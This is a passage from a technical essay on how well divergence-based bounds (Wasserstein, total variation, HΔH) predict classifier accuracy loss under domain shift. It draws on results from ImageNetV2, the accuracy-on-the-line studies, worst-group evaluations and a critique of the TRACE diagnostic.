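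Vepakomma allows for this possibility too, adding that some classifier could do well in forests and terribly on roads.

### Known distances between sets of images

Such calculations are hard to check against real data because the exact W1 between two populations of photographs is almost never known. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) avoided this problem by constructing pairs of populations with a known distance. The researchers started with artificial images from generators trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They then chose one or more random pictures of static as centres and moved each image in a straight line towards one of them.

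To see why this gives the exact distance, let h(x) be the distance from image x to a single centre. Because h is 1-Lipschitz, the gap in its average between the two distributions is a lower limit on W1, while the plan's average distance is an upper limit. Moving an image straight towards the centre lowers h by exactly the distance moved, so the two limits are equal and the plan is optimal. With several centres, each with its own added constant, h(x) is the smallest sum of distance and constant, and the same argument applies.

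The pixel values ran from about −1 to 1, so the distances have to be halved for a scale from 0 to 1:

| Images | Centres | W1, original scale | W1, scale 0 to 1 | Equivalent change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels | 1 | 29.66 | 14.8 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels | 16 | 18.82 | 9.4 | 0.17 |
| CelebA, 64 by 64 pixels | 1 | 58.24 | 29.1 | 0.26 |
| CelebA, 64 by 64 pixels | 16 | 29.78 | 14.9 | 0.13 |

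In photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the same changes per value would give a W1 between about 52 and 104, so distances of this size can remain when the transport plan is optimal. This doesn't confirm the figure of 104, because mixing images with static is quite unlike moving from forests to roads. With L = 1, the bound is vacuous for all four pairs even at the original, much smaller image sizes.

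Stanczuk and colleagues computed an exact W1 of 41.21 between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. An exact calculation is possible because a linear program can find the best pairing. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, matched photographs would differ by 0.74 per value, which is implausibly high, so the values almost certainly covered a wider range.

Both sets came from the same collection. If the photographs were chosen at random, the distance of 41.21 comes from comparing samples instead of whole populations, not from domain shift.

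### Two samples from the same forest

Suppose we draw two samples of 10,000 forest photographs from the same distribution. The population distance is 0, but probably no photograph in one sample exactly matches a photograph in the other. Every transport plan between the samples therefore moves nearly every photograph some distance.

The size of this distance depends on how many ways photographs can vary. Imagine that they vary in d independent directions, each over a range of length 1. The region within a distance r of one sample photograph has a volume proportional to r^d. To cover most of the possibilities, n sample photographs need n · r^d to be around 1, so r is around

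n^(−1/d).

A new photograph is typically about this far from its nearest neighbour in the sample, so every transport plan must move it at least that far to reach a sample photograph.

Dudley derived this rate in 1969. Fournier and Guillin later proved versions that hold with high probability for a finite sample, with an exponent of −1/max(2, d). If d were the number of pixel values, halving the distance between samples would take 2^150,528 times as many photographs.

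Photographs don't vary in 150,528 independent ways. The number of variables needed to describe a distribution is its intrinsic dimension, and Weed and Bach showed that the rate depends on this number instead of the number of pixels. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that natural images have a surprisingly low intrinsic dimension. They checked their estimation methods on artificial images, whose intrinsic dimension can't exceed the number of random inputs to the generator. They found that a classifier needs more training examples when the intrinsic dimension is higher, while the number of pixels has little effect.

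Even a low intrinsic dimension requires too many photographs. Suppose d = 10 and two samples of 10,000 forest photographs are 50 apart. Halving the distance takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data:

| Distance between samples | Photographs in each sample | Bound with L = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 25 | 10 million | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10^21 | 0.02 |

These bounds are for a case with no domain shift. The classifier's measured error rates on the first two samples would usually differ by at most about 0.6 percentage points, but the earth mover's bound would allow a difference of 100 percentage points.

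The intrinsic dimension may well be higher than 10. Stanczuk and colleagues cite Pope and colleagues for a value of around 20 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They repeatedly drew two samples of up to 10,000 points each from the same 20-dimensional normal distribution and measured the distance between them. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that it would take more than 10^20 points to bring the distance below 0.1, and more than 10^40 to bring it below 0.01.

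The distance estimated from samples can even be smaller between two different distributions than between two batches from the same one. Stanczuk and colleagues compared batches of CelebA photographs with other batches from the same collection and with a batch that contained only copies of the average face, and the average face was closer. If every photograph is a distance R from the average, two unrelated photographs are about √2 · R apart in high dimensions, because they differ from the average in nearly perpendicular directions. Pairing the photographs in two batches as closely as possible reduces the distance between the batches, but not below R when the batches are small. Someone who ranked target domains by sample distance could therefore rate copies of a single blurred face as a smaller shift than more photographs from the source.

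### What a sample distance can guarantee

The distance between two samples is, on average, at least the population distance W1(P, Q), which is helpful for an upper bound. Let h be the 1-Lipschitz function whose average differs most between the two populations. The sample distance is the largest difference in averages that any 1-Lipschitz function has between the samples, so it is at least the difference for h. Averaged over many samples, the difference for h equals W1(P, Q).

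Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it can fall below W1 by chance. The values of h span at most the diameter of the space of photographs, which is 388. With n photographs from each domain, we have 95% confidence that

W1(P, Q) ≤ sample distance + 388 · √(log 20 / n).

For n = 10,000 the extra term is about 6.7. So unlike total variation, W1 has an upper limit that we can compute from samples without assuming smooth densities. But the limit can't be small. If two samples from the same forest are 50 apart, the upper limit is 56.7 even though there is no shift.

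Anjidani and colleagues use a different correction, which adds one term for each sample. Each term is an unknown constant times (log(4/δ)/n)^(1/max(d, 2)), where 1 − δ is the confidence level. For n = 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, the factor multiplying the constant is 0.46 if d = 10 and 0.99995 if d is the number of pixel values, although they describe these terms as vanishing remainders.

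For a particular loss, sampling error is a much smaller problem than these rates suggest, because W1 measures the largest gap over all 1-Lipschitz functions. This matters in distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses a model by its worst expected loss over all distributions within some radius of the training sample. An early guarantee used a radius large enough to include the true population, which must be of order n^(−1/max(2, d)). Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that under suitable conditions a radius of order 1/√n is enough, apart from logarithmic factors and a small remainder of order 1/n. The true population may then be outside the radius, but the worst-case loss still bounds the true loss of every model under consideration.

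Ignoring constants, the radius for n = 10,000 and d = 10 falls from 0.40 to 0.01. But Gao assumes that the sample and the population come from the same distribution. The smaller radius therefore accounts only for sampling error in forests, and we would still need to know W1(P, Q) to account for the change from forests to roads.

### Estimates from trained critics

Wasserstein GANs estimate W1 by training a network, called the critic, to act as the function h. A restriction during training is meant to keep the critic's Lipschitz constant at 1.

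If the critic's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the critic gives a lower bound on W1, apart from sampling error. Training usually finds a function far from the best one, so the estimate is too low. Multiplying it by L may give a number below the true loss gap, so the result can't serve as a guaranteed upper bound on that gap.

Stanczuk and colleagues trained critics for 300,000 steps on their two sets of CIFAR-10 photographs, which were 41.21 apart. They used a gradient penalty, which discourages slopes other than 1. Because the penalty doesn't strictly limit slopes to 1, they divided each estimate by the steepest slope they observed. The results were about ten times too small. With L = 0.02 in the same units, the bound should be 0.82, but the critic's estimate would give about 0.08. The critic's true Lipschitz constant may exceed the steepest observed slope, and dividing by it would make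 the estimate even smaller. High dimension isn't the only cause of the error, since in a two-dimensional example the true distance was about seven times the estimate at the end of training.

Without the division by slope, a critic can also overestimate W1. Korotin and colleagues compared several methods on their image pairs and reported the critics' estimates without this correction. The direct estimates below come from the best pairing of 4,096 images from each population. All distances use the original pixel scale, which runs from about −1 to 1.

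| Images | True W1 | Direct estimate | Critic with gradient penalty | Critic with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 centre | 29.66 | 31.16 | 66.25 | 20.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 centres | 18.82 | 25.34 | 36.16 | 13.26 |
| CelebA, 1 centre | 58.24 | 66.03 | 212.07 | 178.77 |
| CelebA, 16 centres | 29.78 | 53.54 | 64.38 | 78.77 |

As expected, the direct estimates are all too high, by 5% to 80%. The critics with a gradient penalty overestimate every distance, so their slopes must have exceeded 1. Spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, should prevent this, but the critics that used it still gave about three times the true value on one CelebA pair. This is probably because common implementations normalise the table of weights in a convolutional layer, not the full operation that applies those weights across the image.

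Korotin and colleagues conclude that none of these training methods estimates W1 reliably, although many give roughly the right direction for moving the images, which is what training a generator requires. For domain shift, a critic with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1 could at least show that the earth mover's bound is vacuous. If its average outputs on forest and road photographs differed by 50 and L were 0.02, then L · W1 would be at least 1, apart from sampling error.

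### A smoothed distance that needs fewer samples

The Sinkhorn divergence, which is computed from the entropic transport cost that Chen and Xia use, has much less sampling error. It is the cost between P and Q minus the average of the cost between P and itself and the cost between Q and itself. In 20 dimensions, with a weight of 100 on the entropy term, Stanczuk and colleagues found that the divergence between two samples of only 500 points from the same distribution was close to 0.

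But the Sinkhorn divergence can be far smaller than W1. As the weight on entropy grows, the best plan approaches random pairing, and the divergence approaches

average distance between P and Q − ½ · (average distance within P + average distance within Q).

This limit never exceeds W1. In the earlier example of a faint brightness change, two photographs from the same domain are about √(2 · 150,528), or 549, standard deviations apart. Two photographs from different domains are typically only 0.014 farther apart than that, while W1 is 3.88. With L = 0.02, using 0.014 in place of W1 would lower the bound from 0.078 to 0.0003. A loss that depends on overall brightness could easily increase by more than 0.0003.

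Anjidani and colleagues approximate W1 with a Sinkhorn divergence by default, so whether their bound holds also depends on the regularization weight. A small enough weight brings the divergence close to W1, but then the estimate again requires enormous samples.

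## How much accuracy models lose under measured shifts

A network can tell ImageNet from ImageNetV2 so reliably that the total variation bound on accuracy loss is at least 64 percentage points. For a model that classifies 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the bound allows accuracy on ImageNetV2 to fall to 16% or lower. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ImageNetV2, reported measured drops of roughly 11 to 14 percentage points.

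### Two test sets rebuilt from scratch

Researchers had been tuning models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so the published scores might have been too high. To check, Recht and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals, with the same mix of keywords. Students had labelled the originals, and two of the researchers labelled the new images. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Paid online workers picked out the ones that showed the right object, and 10,000 of these became the new test set.

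Every model lost accuracy. The last column below gives the drop on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability a.

| Test set and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
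| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

The newest and most heavily tuned models tended to lose the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning had caused the drop. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test was associated with 1.69 extra points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was 1.11. Sampling error is only about one point in either direction. Recht and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from a difference between the distributions, although they can't rule out that tuning accounts for about the same loss in every model.

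Models can lose accuracy under a shift that few people would call a change of domain. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes three versions of a new ImageNet test, all drawn from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed only in how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object. When 73% of workers agreed on average, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher.

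Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of how this could happen. Each image has a difficulty τ, which is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A model with skill s gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaged over all images, its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(1 + σ²)).

If the new images are harder on average but vary just as much in difficulty, μ rises, σ stays the same, and every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The table shows roughly this pattern, especially for CIFAR-10, where drops of 2.9 and 12.5 points are the same size in probits. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) also traces much of the lost accuracy to a larger share of confusing images, such as images of something other than a ship against the sea.

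### Larger shifts

Replicating a test set is about the mildest shift there is. PACS, the collection of objects in different artistic styles, is more demanding. The usual test trains a model on three of the styles and measures its accuracy on the fourth. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) did this with a fixed feature map and trained only the rest of the model, while *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) used a different set-up. These are their results for ordinary training, without any special method for domain shift:

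| Style left out of training | Fixed feature map | Other set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.2% | 95.9% |
| Art | 66.0% | 86.2% |
| Cartoons | 51.8% | 76.0% |
| Sketches | 37.6% | 77.1% |

Guessing among the seven kinds of object would be right about 14% of the time. Anyone can tell a sketch from a photograph, so total variation is presumably close to 1, and the bound vacuous, in every row. Yet both set-ups classified more than 90% of the PACS photographs correctly without training on any of them, although the models had probably learned from other photographs beforehand. Their accuracy on sketches differs by 40 points.

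A target domain can be easy to distinguish from the source without being hard to classify. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trained a classifier on VOC2007, a photograph collection, and tested it on three others. The classifier got 98.3% right on Caltech101, so its error rate can't have risen by more than 1.7 percentage points, whatever it was on VOC2007. On LabelMe it got 59.4% right.

What counts as a shift is less clear for models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text from the web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web-scale training data covers so many domains that it may already include the test domain. A small drop in accuracy could then mean only that the model had already seen the target domain in training.

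### Accuracies on a line

The drops on the replication tests were smaller than the bound allows and also very regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy on the probit scale. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

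"Accuracy on the Line" fits a line relating models' accuracy on the target to their accuracy on the source. The line's R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that it accounts for, was 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2 (a replication of CIFAR-10) and 0.996 for ImageNetV2. It was 0.984 for satellite images, where the models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and the target was the worst-performing region in 2016 to 2018. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other old methods were on the same line as neural networks. Training longer or on more source data moved a model along the line but not off it.

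Miller and colleagues contrast this with bounds like M · TV, which confine target accuracy to a band around the diagonal, where source and target accuracy are equal. A narrow band makes target accuracy predictable because it must be close to source accuracy, but a wide band gives no indication of where inside it target accuracy will fall. In their experiments, target accuracy was often well below source accuracy and still easy to predict.

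### One direction that transfers and one that doesn't

Vepakomma finds the line surprising too, and derives it from a toy model. Let x be the vector of features of a photograph. In the source, the log-odds that its label is "cat" are

β · ⟨x, CAT + α · I⟩,

where the brackets denote an inner product. CAT is a direction that indicates a cat in any dataset. I is a direction peculiar to the source, where people might have photographed their cats mostly indoors, and α is the strength of that association. A smaller β means that the features say less about the label, so the dataset is harder. The target has the same CAT but its own β′, α′ and I′.

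A linear classifier is also a direction, C. The notes score it by

A_P(C) = β · ⟨C, CAT + α · I⟩

on the source, and by the corresponding expression on the target. (They call this accuracy, but it is a log-odds and not a percentage.) Gradient descent moves C in the direction that raises the source score fastest, which is CAT + αI. After training,

C = s · (CAT + αI)/|CAT + αI|² + noise,

where s depends on how well the training went. If the noise is perpendicular to the other directions, the source score is simply βs.

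Now suppose that CAT, I and I′ are all perpendicular to each other. The part of C that lies along I is then useless on the target, and

A_Q(C) = β′ · s · |CAT|²/(|CAT|² + α²|I|²).

Write θ for α|I|/|CAT|, the strength of the peculiar direction relative to the transferable one. Then the target score is β′s/(1 + θ²), so

A_Q(C) = β′/(β(1 + θ²)) · A_P(C).

The classifiers differ only in s, which cancels out of the slope, so they all lie on one line. The slope is less than 1 if the target is harder, and it falls further the more the source's peculiarity contributed to training. For example, the slope is 0.72 when β′ = 0.9β and θ = 0.5. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the source then has 89% accuracy on the target, and one with 99% on the source has 96.5% on the target.

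This result depends on the target's peculiarity being unrelated to the source's. Suppose it is the exact opposite, so that cats are outdoors in the target as consistently as they were indoors in the source. Then α′I′ = −αI, and the same calculation gives a slope of

β′(1 − θ²)/(β(1 + θ²)).

If θ is greater than 1, the slope is negative, so classifiers that do better on the source do worse on the target.

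Miller and colleagues' model uses a similar idea. Each class is a normal distribution. The shift rescales the class means and the spread, and moves the means in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any classifier chosen without knowledge of it, so the movement has almost no effect on accuracy. With 100,000 dimensions, a spread of 1 and a movement of length 0.5, the movement changes the target accuracy by at most 0.004 probits with 95% probability. The rescaling determines the slope. The argument fails if an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the classifier.

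### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the linear trend without modeling the data. They start from the fact that image classifiers make similar mistakes. For every pair among 66 ImageNet models, they computed how often the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong. This rate was less than 9% for all pairs and less than 5% for 76% of them.

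Suppose three models have source accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every photograph that a weaker one does. Then all three get 60% of the source photographs right, only the better two get another 10% right, and only the best gets a further 10% right. Suppose these three kinds of photograph make up 45%, 12% and 13% of the target. The target accuracies are then 45%, 57% and 70%. If we plot target accuracy against source accuracy, the middle model is only half a point off the line through the other two. The share of photographs that all three models get right can change by any amount without bending the line, because it shifts all three target accuracies equally. The points stay near a line as long as the other two shares change by similar factors.

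The shift has to be limited only for particular events, such as "these two models are right and that one is wrong". The 66 models give 274,560 such events. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, their probabilities fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, give or take less than one percentage point. Total variation covers every event, so it can be near 1 even when the shift is limited for these particular events.

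Neither half of the explanation is enough on its own. If the target had 50%, 40% and 0% of the three kinds of photograph, the accuracies would be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line. If the models made their mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one to ImageNetV2 could change accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. With perfectly ordered models, the same limits on the shift would keep the middle model within 5.5 points of the line.

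### Why the line is not a guarantee

Both explanations depend on conditions that have to be checked on the target. Checking Mania and Sra's conditions requires labelled target photographs, so their explanation accounts for lines already observed but doesn't guarantee that a new one will appear. Fitting a line also requires target labels. However, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) finds that the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows a line too, and measuring agreement doesn't require labels.

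A fitted line can also fail for models unlike the ones used to fit it. Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10 is

new accuracy = 1.69 · original accuracy − 72.7%,

which is negative for any model below 43%. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without any further training follow a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both tests. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, R² was 0.881 for models that had first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models that hadn't.

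A small change to the shift can also change R² substantially. R² was 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, and 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

The relation between source and target accuracy can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the label, and deliberately mislabelled some of the training images. Among models that had memorised all the wrong labels, those with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The relation was positive without the wrong labels, even though the misleading clue was still there. It was also positive, but weaker, for models that stopped training before they had memorised all the wrong labels.

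They prove a related result for linear classifiers. To memorise wrong labels, a classifier may have to put a little weight on many features that have nothing to do with the task. A shift in any one of these features hardly matters, but the effects add up. Suppose the classifier gives n irrelevant features the same weight, and the shift moves each of them by 0.5 on average in the unfavourable direction, with a random spread of 1. If the classifier's highest score is 10 times that weight, the theorem says that the shift makes it misclassify a typical positive example with probability at least

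1 − exp(−n · (0.5 − 10/n)²/2).

This is 0 for n = 20, 71% for n = 40 and 99.97% for n = 100. More training data doesn't necessarily help, because it brings more wrong labels to memorise. In the linear experiments, larger datasets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy when some labels were wrong.

### Failures that an average hides

Models might do well on standard benchmarks only because the benchmarks are too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks don't include the harmful kind of shift, in which a clue that helped on the source data becomes misleading. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and might label any animal on grass a cow.

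Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing test sets for these cases. One was Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. Thousands of models were trained on photographs from three camera locations and tested on those from a fourth. Over all 6,122 target photographs, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.89. But on a selected 16% of the photographs the correlation was −0.77, so the models with the highest source accuracy tended to have the lowest accuracy on that subset. The selected photographs included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rest resembled the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

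Selecting photographs to get a low correlation will turn up some by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the photographs using some of the models and computed the correlation on others. Difficulty alone didn't explain the effect, since the correlation was near zero on the photographs that models most often got wrong. The share of the target on which they could find a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% for PACS to about three quarters for a collection of chest X-rays. A negative correlation doesn't measure how many points of accuracy any model lost, though, and finding the photographs requires target labels.

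If we know in advance which combinations might cause errors, we can measure accuracy on them directly. Waterbirds pastes birds onto pictures of land or water, and Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in different surroundings. People usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of object and surroundings. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) gives the example of dogs that usually wear collars and cats that usually don't, where the difficult groups are cats with collars and dogs without.

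A rare group can do very badly without much effect on the average. Suppose 5% of a classifier's test photographs come from roads and the rest from forests, and its error rate is 2% overall. If all the mistakes are on road photographs, the error rate there is 2/5, or 40%. When the classifier moves to a target that consists only of road photographs like these, it loses 38 points. (The total variation distance is 0.95, so the bound would allow 95.)

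Recent models can fail completely on some group. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) measured the worst-group accuracy of compressed versions of CLIP on eight datasets. On ImageNet-D, which contains generated pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, worst-group accuracy was 0%, and the masking method under study didn't improve it. The worst group may be small, so average accuracy could still have been well above 0.

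### The same shift with different models

The total variation bound has the same value for every model with the same M, so it has to be large enough for the worst possible model. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the domain classifier separates the two sets with 81.8% accuracy. A hypothetical model that is right on every photograph this classifier attributes to ImageNet, and wrong on every other, would lose about 64 points. The ordinary models that Recht and colleagues tested lost far less.

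But ordinary models do sometimes fail this badly. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital outside the training data. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

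When M = 1, the loss gap can't exceed the total variation distance, so a 45-point loss means the distance between these hospitals is at least 0.45, apart from sampling error. Any valid bound based only on M and TV, however tight its proof, must therefore allow a 45-point loss for all of these models, including the ones that lost almost nothing. Source accuracy doesn't distinguish the models either, since they all scored 95%.

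## Measuring shift in features or through a restricted set of classifiers

Total variation and pixel distances count many differences that a model barely responds to. We can get a smaller bound by comparing only the features a network extracts from the photographs, or by counting only the differences that some set of classifiers could detect.

### Moving features instead of pixels

A typical image classifier has a feature map φ, which turns a photograph x into a vector z = φ(x), and a final layer that predicts the label from z. In ResNet-50, z has 2,048 entries. Two photographs with the same z get the same prediction, so we can apply the earth mover's bound to the features instead of the pixels.

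Suppose that a photograph with features z has the same probability of showing a dog in both domains. The average loss at z is then the same function in both domains, and the earlier proof, with a transport plan between feature vectors, gives

loss gap ≤ (L_g + M · K) · W1(forest features, road features).

Here L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of z for a fixed label, and K limits how fast the label probabilities change with z. The proof doesn't use distances between photographs, so the feature map doesn't need to be Lipschitz.

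L_g is easy to compute if the final layer is linear, because there is no need to multiply the spectral norms of 50 layers. With two labels, the margin's Lipschitz constant is exactly the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. If that length is 1 and the ramp loss has a width of 5, L_g is 0.2.

If the feature map has a Lipschitz constant L_φ, the feature distance is at most L_φ times the pixel distance. So L_g times the feature distance is never larger than a pixel bound that uses the product L_g · L_φ. But it can be larger than a pixel bound that uses the true L, which may be far below that product.

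The feature distance can be small even when the backgrounds differ completely. If φ gives the same vector for a dog among trees and the same dog on tarmac, the two photographs are 0 apart instead of 104. Fewer dimensions also mean less sampling error. If we used only one feature, the score for "dog" minus the score for "no dog", a few thousand photographs would be enough to estimate W1 well.

But the label condition becomes harder to satisfy as the features discard more information. With the score as the only feature, photographs with a given score must be as likely to show a dog in one domain as in the other. Suppose every photograph has a score of 4, and 95% of them show a dog in forests but only 70% on roads. The feature distance is 0, but the error rises from 5% to 30%. This can happen even under covariate shift in the photographs, because different photographs can have the same score.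 *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* treats raw inputs and learned features in the same way and allows random labels, which are necessary for features even when each photograph has only one correct label.

Rescaling the features doesn't tighten the bound, just as changing the pixel units didn't, because L_g rises by the same factor as W1 falls. So a smaller feature distance isn't evidence of a smaller shift unless we also check L_g.

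*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) splits the target error into three parts: the source error, the effect of labels differing between domains at the same features, and the effect of the feature distributions differing. Domain-adversarial training, which trains the feature map to fool a domain classifier, reduces the first and third parts but can increase the second, for example when the two domains contain different proportions of dogs, as explained earlier.

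Their alternative requires only that no feature vector z is more than 1 + β times as likely in the target as in the source. The third part is then at most β times the source error, because the extra target probability at each z is at most β times the source probability there. If cats make up half the source images and three quarters of the target images, β = 0.5 is large enough for all the target cats to be mapped to the features of source cats. With a source error of 5%, the third part is then at most 2.5 percentage points. Bounding the second part still requires some knowledge of the target labels.

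### TRACE as a diagnostic

TRACE, the method of Anjidani and colleagues, also measures distances between features, but it doesn't bound the error of one model on a new domain. Suppose the makers retrain the dog classifier on road photographs. TRACE tries to bound how much the expected loss on forest photographs changes when the new model replaces the old one. It adds together:

- the difference between training and validation loss for each model
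- √2 times the average distance between the two models' scores on the new data
- a shift penalty, which is the sum of the two models' 99th-percentile slopes, times a feature distance, times a scale factor
- allowances for sampling error

Anjidani and colleagues describe the result as a diagnostic. It isn't a certificate, partly because a percentile of observed slopes can't replace a Lipschitz constant, as explained earlier. The shift penalty also has problems.

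TRACE's slopes measure how fast the loss changes with the pixels, but its distance is between features from a frozen ResNet-50, scaled to length 1. The scale factor has to convert feature distances into pixel distances, and its default value is 1. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, while two unrelated photographs are about 116 apart in the pixel units used earlier. The factor would therefore have to be at least 58 for such a pair, and no finite factor works if two different photographs have the same features. The feature bound above doesn't help, because the models under test don't make their predictions from the frozen features.

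The default distance also uses squared Euclidean costs. If a shift moves every feature vector by 0.1, W1 is 0.1 but the squared cost is 0.01, so the penalty is ten times too small.

TRACE could still rank updates correctly. Anjidani and colleagues tested this on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. They fine-tuned a model trained on real photographs on sketches to make 20 candidate replacements. The score was the distance between the old and new models' outputs plus a shift penalty for the new model. Its rank correlation with the change in loss on photographs was 0.944. A baseline that uses only the model's confidence had a correlation of −0.874. The negative sign presumably means that loss rose less for more confident models, so the baseline also ranked the updates well.

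An update counted as harmful if it raised the loss on photographs by more than some threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Threshold for harm | AUROC, TRACE | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.13 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 0.23 | 0.984 | 0.984 |

At the threshold of 0.13, 11 of the 20 updates were harmful, which gives 99 pairs. An AUROC of 0.980 means the baseline misranked two of them. TRACE's advantage is therefore small, and it appears at only one of the three thresholds.

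The test also provides little evidence about the feature distance. All 20 candidates involved the same shift from photographs to sketches, so the feature distance was nearly constant. Anjidani and colleagues acknowledge that the score was in effect just the distance between the two models' outputs.

In another DomainNet experiment, they fine-tuned a photograph model on paintings, adding 50 labelled paintings per round. One policy chose paintings by transport distance and the other by maximum mean discrepancy. They say that TRACE revealed a hidden drawback of the discrepancy policy, because the model's outputs had changed much more under it by the end. But in every round, the error on photographs changed less under the discrepancy policy (by 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points) than under the transport policy (by 5.1 to 8.7 points).

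They also report that the bound was usually only five to nine times the true change under the first policy. But the first ratio, 7.34, comes from dividing a score of 42.74 by a change of 5.82 percentage points. Written as a fraction, the change is 0.0582 and the ratio is about 730. An error rate can't change by more than 1, so 42.74 is vacuous as a bound on that change.

### Distances defined by a set of classifiers

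Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, count only events on which two available classifiers disagree, as mentioned earlier. If H is the set of available classifiers, the HΔH divergence is

d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|.

The distance in their bound is half of this, so the factor of 2 cancels. Half the divergence never exceeds total variation.

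Half the HΔH divergence can be far smaller than TV. Suppose one camera records brightness only as even numbers from 0 to 1,998, all equally likely, and another records only odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, also equally likely. TV is 1, because the number's last digit identifies the camera. But if every available classifier outputs "dog" whenever the brightness is above some threshold, two classifiers disagree only on the interval between their thresholds. The counts of even and odd numbers in any interval differ by at most one. Each camera has 1,000 possible values, so half the HΔH divergence is only 0.001.

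This works because no available classifier can separate even numbers from odd ones. But the distance is often still large for linear classifiers on a network's features. If one of them tells forests from roads with accuracy a, we can pair it with a linear classifier that always outputs "no dog". The two disagree exactly where the first predicts "dog", so half the divergence is at least 2a − 1, the same lower bound a domain classifier gives for total variation.

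Unlike total variation, the HΔH divergence has a useful upper limit from samples if H is simple enough. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For m photographs from each domain and a VC dimension of v, Ben-David and colleagues allow for a sampling error of

4 · √((2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m),

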